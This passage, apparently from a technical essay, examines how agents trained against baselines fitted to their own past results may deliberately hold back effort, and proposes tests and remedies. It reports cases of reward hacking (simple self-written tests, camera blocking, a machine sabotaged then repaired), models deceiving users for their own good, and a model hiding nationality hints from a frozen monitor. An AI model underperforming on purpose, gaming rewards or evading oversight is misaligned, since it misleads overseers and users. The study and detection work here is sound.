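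The conversations lasted only one or two steps. In exploratory experiments with up to 10 steps, harmful behavior did not increase significantly, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective. This result is therefore weak evidence that a long horizon is safe.

Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of intent in the model's written reasoning. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. The researchers note that such text may not reflect the process that produced the answer. An agent that held back might write that the task was hard, so a designer who relied on its explanation would learn little about whether it was counting on the next retraining.

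### Language models paid for beating their own record

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tests whether a language-model agent holds back when measured against a baseline fitted to its own past performance. Researchers have reported that some models deliberately underperform on tests, which suggests that models can hold back, but not that training against a baseline causes them to.

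The nearest design comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*. After each attempt at a task, the model gives itself a progress score φ between 0 and 1. Its bonus is

max(φ − Φ, 0),

where Φ is the highest average success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task achieved. The bonus comes on top of the ordinary reward for success.

This baseline can rise but never fall, so the agent can't lower it by doing badly, but it could still keep Φ from rising. Suppose a success is worth 1 and the agent always scores its progress at 0.8. At any steady success rate p below 0.8, its average reward is p + (0.8 − p) = 0.8. An agent that counted rewards from later rounds of training would therefore have no reason to improve until its success rate reached 0.8. If a success were worth 10, the agent would keep nine tenths of the reward for improving.

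Zhang and colleagues train the model with GRPO, which does not count later rounds, so the agent should not learn to hold back. The results are consistent with this: compared with standard training, success rates rose from 77.3 to 91.7 percent on simulated household tasks and from 11.2 to 32.6 percent on a box-pushing puzzle. But the model also had a memory of lessons from earlier attempts, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the moving baseline.

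Other recent systems refit a different part of the reward. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, which penalizes running time as described earlier, has the agent predict its reward rate from the history of its own attempts. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) recomputes the scale of the reward at the start of each training segment, partly from the spread of the gains predicted for the model's earlier proposals. If rewards are divided by that scale, a model could increase its later rewards by making proposals whose predicted gains are similar. The paper limits how small the scale can get by also measuring the spread of three reference runs.

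### Three tests a designer can run

A designer who retrains a baseline can test directly whether the agent is holding back. The tests have to compare raw outcomes y, because the reward y − b changes with the baseline even if the agent's behavior doesn't.

The designer can test for this influence by freezing the baseline in some runs, chosen at random before training starts, and retraining it in the rest. If the agent takes the prediction as fixed, outcomes should be the same in both groups. If it accounts for how its outcomes change later predictions, outcomes should be higher in the frozen group. In the running example with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, such an agent's effort would be 1.00 with a frozen baseline and 0.09 with a retrained one.

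Freezing the baseline late in training is less informative, because an agent that holds back out of habit may take a long time to stop. The test also requires a reward that falls by one unit for each unit the prediction rises. If the agent instead earns a bonus for reaching the baseline, the level at which the designer freezes it can change the agent's effort even if the agent ignores retraining.

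To test whether an agent influences its baseline, the designer randomly marks some steps as counting toward retraining and shows the agent the marks. Lower outcomes on the marked steps suggest that the agent is acting to keep later baseline predictions low. The marking must be random because steps just before a scheduled retraining may differ in other ways, such as the mix of tasks. Finding no drop proves little if the agent can't recognize the marks.

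**Changing the lag.** The designer can delay the moment when a result first affects the baseline. If an outcome enters the predictions L steps later, the incentive share becomes

1 − γᴸα/(1 − γ + γα).

This calculation, again an illustration, gives the following levels of effort for α = 0.1.

| Lag L | Takes b as fixed | Optimizes through b, γ = 0.9 | Optimizes through b, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
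| 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The lag before effort recovers indicates the time horizon over which training optimizes. If this lag is much longer than the agent's own horizon, a selection loop may be responsible.

The tests can also help to separate a learned habit from knowledge of the retraining process, if the designer watches when the behavior changes.

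| Test | Agent takes the baseline as fixed | Agent has learned a habit of holding back | Agent uses information about retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the baseline from the start of training | No difference | Higher outcomes in frozen runs | Higher outcomes in frozen runs |
| Tell a trained agent that its baseline is now frozen | No change | Outcomes rise only with further training | Outcomes rise at once |
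| Introduce marks for steps that count | No dip | A dip appears only after training with the marks | A dip appears as soon as the agent understands the marks |
| Lengthen the lag | No change | Outcomes rise with further training | Outcomes rise once the agent learns of the new lag |

An immediate response still does not prove knowledge, because the announcement might resemble something the agent saw in training. Varying the wording, and sometimes announcing a change that would make holding back *more* profitable, would help rule this out.

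### What to randomize, and how many trials it takes

Statisticians have formalized such tests for predictions that affect their own outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) assign a prediction of 0 or 1 to each case at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Random assignment is necessary because a model's own predictions depend on the case. For instance, a baseline gives higher predictions for easy tasks, whose outcomes would be better even if the predictions had no effect.

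This test would miss the problem if applied unchanged to a rewarded agent. When the reward is y − b, randomly raising and lowering the baseline b doesn't change the agent's effort, whether it works fully or holds back. The designer has to randomize the retraining rule instead.

With that change, the sample-size calculation carries over to outcomes that are either successes or failures. If the success rates under two rules are p₀ and p₁, Gower-Winter and Krempl's estimate for a 5 percent significance level is

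N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

attempts in each group. For success rates of 50 and 60 percent, this gives about 190. For 50 and 52 percent, it gives about 4,800. At these sizes, the expected test statistic only just reaches the threshold, so the test would detect the difference about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detection takes roughly twice as many attempts.

Small effects may be impossible to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl applied their test to a fashion website that had displayed recommended items in randomly chosen positions. In the full data for men's clothing, position had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but the test detected it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000.

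The formula also assumes independent attempts, but all attempts in a training run come from the same evolving agent. When the designer freezes the baseline for whole runs, the number of runs matters more than the number of attempts. A drop in effort from 1.00 to 0.09 should be visible in a handful of runs, but a drop of a few percent could easily be hidden by ordinary variation between runs. Marking individual steps requires fewer runs because each run contains both conditions.

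A pooled comparison can also miss effects that differ between tasks. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that predictions have a uniform effect across cases and warn that their test may miss effects that vary. An agent has less reason to hold back on rare tasks than on common ones, so a designer should compare outcomes separately for each kind of task.

If the designer switches between retraining rules within a run, each rule must stay in place long enough for the agent to adapt. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that alternates the predictions assigned to different groups of cases and checks whether the mix of incoming cases shifts. In the simulations, longer trial periods made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. When there was no effect, the method still detected one in up to 20 percent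 of repetitions, despite a significance threshold of 1 percent. A designer can measure this false positive rate by running the same comparison with identical retraining rules in both groups.

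## Choosing the order of play by design

When an agent holds back to keep its baseline low, the simplest change is to move the baseline out of the reward and into the learning rule, where the agent gains nothing by lowering it. This isn't possible when the reward is a payment to someone else's agent, or when the designer uses it to compare agents that worked on different tasks. In those cases the baseline has to stay in the reward, and the designer has to stop the agent from gaining when the baseline moves.

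### Accuracy against incentive

As an earlier calculation showed, the retraining speed that makes the baseline most accurate also removes most of a patient agent's incentive. The remedies below start from nearly the same setting: y = d + x + noise, where the noise has variance 1, the easiness d drifts with a variance of 0.01 per step, and the agent's discount factor is γ = 0.99. (The calculations with the running example are again illustrations and come from no paper.)

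The *tracking error* is the mean squared gap between the prediction and the true average outcome. It is lowest, at 0.11, when α is about 0.095, where the agent's effort is 0.10. At α = 0.01, the tracking error is 0.51 and effort is 0.50. Retraining faster than the most accurate speed makes both worse, with a tracking error of 0.35 and effort of 0.02 at α = 0.5.

Slowing the baseline loses more accuracy when the designer can measure outcomes with little noise, which makes the dilemma worse. With a noise variance of 1, most of the predictor's total error is noise that no retraining speed can remove, so the loss is modest. With a variance of 0.01, the most accurate speed would be 0.62, and slowing the baseline to 0.01 would raise its total error about twentyfold.

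### Slower, rarer or later retraining

Freezing the baseline restores full effort, but the mean squared tracking error then grows by 0.01 at every step. After 1,000 steps, the prediction is typically off by about 3, which is three times what the agent adds at full effort.

Short of a complete freeze, the designer can choose a very small α. The designer can also retrain in blocks, using the average outcome of each block as the prediction throughout the next. A third option is to keep updating at α = 0.095 but wait a fixed number of steps before adding each result to the record. The table gives the tracking error at which each method reaches a given average effort.

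| Average effort | Small α | Blocks | Delayed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Using a small α and adding a delay are about equally efficient at half effort, but delay is much more efficient close to full effort. With a small α, a good result starts to raise predictions at once, while discounting still gives them substantial weight. A delay of about 450 steps moves the whole rise to a time that gets almost no weight when γ = 0.99.

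Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) use delay in the same way in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. In their model, a *principal* moves first in every round and tries to learn the agent's unknown payoffs from its responses. An agent that expects to play for a long time may respond badly on purpose to mislead the principal. If the principal reacts to each response only after D rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent can gain at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) by misleading the principal, so the agent never gives up more than that in the current round. Keeping this figure below 0.01 with γ = 0.99 takes a delay of about 920 rounds. That is twice the delay in the example, because the bound has to cover every way of gaining from a misled principal.

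The delay makes the principal learn more slowly. The simplest method runs D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the losses from learning by D. For several kinds of game, Haghtalab and colleagues found methods that only add a term to the loss, which grows with the agent's horizon. In two settings, they also covered a principal who doesn't know γ, by running several copies with successively longer delays. Their agent's payoffs don't drift, so the principal eventually finishes learning. In the running example, however, each step of delay adds 0.01 to the tracking error for as long as the designer uses the baseline.

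All these methods depend on the designer keeping to the schedule. Laffont and Tirole show the value of such a promise in a two-period model of a regulator and a firm. The firm knows its own efficiency, but the regulator sees only the firm's costs. A regulator who can make binding promises offers the same terms in both periods and ignores what the first-period costs revealed, which "eliminates dynamics and ratcheting."

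Without a binding promise, a firm that reveals its efficiency gets second-period terms that leave it no profit. If it instead matches the costs of a slightly less efficient firm, it loses almost nothing in the first period, because those costs are close to its best choice, and it makes a real profit in the second. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period terms can then make every type of firm reveal its efficiency. They conclude that firms in this position can be given only weak incentives.

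They give two reasons why such promises fail: one administration cannot bind the next, and contracts are costly to write when the future is hard to foresee. A team that inherits a stale baseline and the data to correct it will be under similar pressure to retrain it. If the team needs accurate forecasts for planning, it can train a second predictor that is never used in the reward, which removes one reason to retrain the baseline.

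Trust can sometimes replace a formal promise. SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports a study by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill, who found that managers did not raise targets unfairly when they and their subordinates trusted each other, and that employees kept performing after meeting their targets. For an agent that learns by trial and error, what the designer announces matters less than what the designer does, because training responds to the retrainings that fall within the credit horizon.

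### Other agents' results

The designer can keep the baseline up to date without weakening the agent's incentive by fitting the baseline to other agents' results on the same tasks. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes this for regulated monopolies, which usually have little reason to reduce their costs. Each firm's price depends on the costs of identical firms, so a firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings. In equilibrium, every firm chooses the efficient level of cost reduction. Shleifer also extends the scheme to firms with observable differences and compares it to Medicare's practice of paying hospitals by the patient's diagnostic group.

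In the running example, suppose nine other agents face the same d. Averaging their outcomes reduces the noise, so the most accurate baseline can move faster, at α = 0.26, and its tracking error falls to 0.04. The agent's own results never enter the record, so its share is 1. The designer therefore gets both a better prediction and full effort.

Companies set targets partly this way. *Ratcheting and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda, Arellano and Davila, 2014) studied 376 branches of a travel retailer over five years. After controlling for each branch's own past results, it found that supervisors also considered the performance of comparable branches when setting targets. *The Tao of target setting* (2015), a summary from Davila's business school, IESE, explains that the comparison helps supervisors tell lasting gains from temporary ones. New technology tends to raise results at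 every branch, while a jump at a single branch may come from effort its staff can't sustain.

This evidence concerns how supervisors set targets and doesn't establish that the branches worked harder. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues, 2018) addresses incentives directly, offering a model and evidence that including peers' past results in targets can weaken the ratchet effect.

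The peers have to be separate agents, which is a serious problem when they are copies of one model. If training credits each copy only with its own rewards, the share is still 1. But a designer might try several versions of the model, run ten copies of each, and keep the version with the highest average reward after many retrainings. When all the copies of a version improve by one unit, their baselines rise too. If this selection weights later rewards as the agent does, the share falls to 0.04, which is worse than the 0.09 of a single agent because the more accurate baseline also catches up faster.

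Separate agents might instead collude by all idling. If all ten work, each gets −1/2 after effort is subtracted, and if all ten idle, each gets 0. But an agent that works while the others idle gets 1/2, so separately trained agents have a reason to break the agreement. Copies that always act alike can't break it this way, because one can't work while the others idle.

A baseline built from peers also penalizes an agent for helping them. With nine peers, an agent that raises one peer's outcome by one unit loses about 0.11 because its own later baseline predictions rise. Holzhacker, Kramer and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Target Setting and Cooperation*, found that companies give peer information less weight when setting targets if cooperation among peers is more important.

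### Ending the credit horizon at each retraining

A designer who controls the training can treat each retraining as the end of an episode, so that no action gets credit for rewards that come after the next retraining. The agent's share is then 1 even if the designer retrains after every step, as long as the reward for its effort arrives within the same step.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to agents that cheat over several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." Training credits each action only with its immediate reward, and an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action seems for the future. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward when choosing an action.

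One of the MONA experiments resembles the problem of a movable baseline. A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them, so its first step set the standard for its second. The model was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for making them thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

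However, long tasks lose their training signal. Suppose each unit of effort produces a reward 20 steps later and the designer retrains every 100 steps. Effort in the last 20 steps of each cycle then gets no credit, so the agent idles for a fifth of the time. If the reward takes more than 100 steps to arrive, the agent never works.

The overseer's approval is meant to fill this gap, but it has to be good enough to learn from. In one of MONA's test environments, an agent can block a camera to score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that ordinary training led to this behavior in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behavior in 99.9 percent. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned estimate, no cheating appeared, but the best version behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.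 That version trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the short training may explain much of the shortfall.

Approval can also restore the agent's incentive to hold back. If the overseer estimates the agent's future *reward*, the estimate includes the later baseline, so a weak result looks useful because it will lower the baseline's later predictions. To avoid this, the overseer has to estimate future outcomes instead.

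A more selective method keeps the long horizon. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes *path-specific objectives*, which remove an agent's incentive to control certain parts of its environment rather than trying to specify a better reward for them. The paper calls these parts *delicate* because they are easy to influence and their desired state is hard to specify. For a retrained baseline, the designer could credit an action with later outcomes but leave later predictions out of the sum. The agent would still get a training signal on long tasks but would gain nothing from a lower baseline. A designer who only pays for the results of an agent that somebody else trains can't use this method, because it requires control over how training assigns credit.

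### A larger reward

If the agent keeps only a fraction of each extra unit, the designer can scale up its reward to compensate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the inverse of the incentive share is 10.9. An agent whose reward is 10.9(y − b) keeps one full unit of reward for each extra unit of outcome, so it chooses x = 1, and the baseline stays as accurate as before.

The designer has to know the agent's discount factor to get this right. The table shows the results of applying the factor of 10.9 to agents with other horizons.

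| Agent's actual γ | Effort | Outcome minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | −48.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | −10.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.995 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

An agent that ignores later rewards overshoots to x = 10.9, where the cost of the work far exceeds its value. Undershooting does much less harm, so a designer unsure of the horizon should choose a smaller factor.

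Even the right discount factor fails near the end of a run, because few later predictions remain that could lower the agent's reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 chooses an effort of 4.1 when ten steps remain and 10.9 at the last step. Laffont and Tirole describe a similar problem with regulated firms. The regulator has to offer generous first-period terms to make an efficient firm reveal itself, but a less efficient firm can accept those terms and then quit before the second period.

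Rescaling also increases the variance of the reward by a factor of about 119, but the payoff differences the agent has to learn from are no larger than they would be with a fixed baseline and an unscaled reward.

### What would have happened without the agent

The designer can also subtract the outcome that would have occurred if the agent had done nothing. In the running example, this *inaction baseline* is d. The agent's effort can't change it, so the share is 1 and the average reward at full effort is 1 instead of 0. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the same comparison to evaluate agents, and defines performance as detrimental if it is worse than deploying no agent.

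To estimate d, the designer has to observe what happens without the agent. Suppose the designer switches the agent off on one step in ten and trains the predictor only on those steps. With α = 0.27, the tracking error averages 0.33. The agent works fully on the other nine steps, so average effort is 0.90. This design is more accurate and more productive than the slow baseline with α = 0.01.

The method works for outcomes that change by themselves, such as sales or electricity use. It helps little with the coding agent described earlier, because a bug that nobody works on stays unfixed whether the program is easy or hard. The inaction baseline would be zero for both, and the reward would again favor easy programs.

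For such tasks, the designer could compare the agent with a frozen earlier version of itself. That version has to start from the original task, not from a situation the agent has shaped. Farquhar and colleagues saw what can go wrong when they trained a language model to remove applicants' nationality from loan applications. They based the approval on the decisions a frozen model made after reading the rewritten applications. The trained model learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints. An agent rewarded for beating a frozen model would instead aim to leave that model in situations where it does badly.

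Inaction baselines have produced odd behavior in another setting. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The size of the penalty depends on the designer's choice of baseline.

- With the *starting state* as the baseline, changes that would have happened anyway count against the agent. In one test, it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone.
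- With *inaction* as the baseline, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back so that it broke. An intact vase would have counted as a continuing change, since it would have broken without the agent.
- With *stepwise inaction*, the agent compares acting with not acting at each step, starting from the current situation. An agent that used this baseline and planned several steps ahead passed all five tests.

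An agent rewarded with y − b has no reason to put the vase back, because a better outcome always earns more. Stepwise inaction, the baseline that did best in those tests, is the dangerous one here. Suppose a machine produces one unit per step, and the agent loosens a part so that the machine will stop at the next step. The current output doesn't change, so the agent loses nothing. At the next step, doing nothing would give an output of 0, so the agent earns 1 by repairing the machine. It can repeat this forever without improving the output.

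A baseline that assumes the agent *never* acted avoids this, because the machine would have kept running. Turner and colleagues handle delayed effects by comparing the consequences of each choice over several steps. In the machine example, that would penalize the agent for the later damage at the step when it loosened the part.

### Who should lead

The table compares the remedies in the running example, along with what happens if the assumption behind each one is false.

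| Design | Tracking error | Average effort | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining after every step, α = 0.095 | 0.11 | 0.10 | |
| Results delayed by 450 steps | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.10 if the designer drops the delay |
| Baseline from nine peers | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 if selection compares whole groups of copies |
| Credit ends at each retraining | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0 if effort pays off only after the next retraining |
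| Reward multiplied by 10.9 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 10.9 if the agent is myopic |
| Agent switched off on one step in ten | 0.33 | 0.90 | No correction for difficulty if nothing happens without the agent |

Independent peers are the best choice where they exist. Without them, a designer who controls the training should change how it assigns credit, and one who doesn't should switch the agent off now and then or delay the results. Rescaling makes sense only after the designer has measured the agent's horizon, for example by changing the lag and seeing when its effort recovers.

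Sometimes the designer can simply let the agent lead. The agent keeps most of its incentive if its horizon is much shorter than the baseline's memory, or if each kind of task comes up rarely. The effect of keeping a smaller share of the incentive also depends on the penalty for effort. In the running example, each unit of effort carries a larger penalty than the one before, so a smaller share always means less work. If every unit up to some limit instead carries the same penalty, the agent works fully whenever its share exceeds that penalty. With a share of 0.09, it works fully at a penalty of 0.05 per unit and not at all at 0.20. A language model whose training doesn't penalize careful work might therefore lose little effort, although the weaker signal would slow its learning.

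Letting the agent lead can even be better when much of its effort goes into looking good, as in the regression example where both sides gained. Suppose the agent can also inflate its measured outcome by m, at a cost of m²/2, and each unit of inflation does the designer h units of harm. The agent chooses both x and m equal to its incentive share, so the designer gets

share × (1 − h).

If h is below 1, the designer wants the share to be as high as possible. If h is above 1, a stronger incentive does more harm than good, so an agent that holds back does less damage. Fixing the measure would be better still, because a smaller share can at best reduce the loss to zero.

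The baseline should lead when the designer needs real work that takes the agent effort, the same tasks recur, and the credit horizon spans several retrainings. When the baseline leads, its level matters only for rewards such as a bonus for reaching it.
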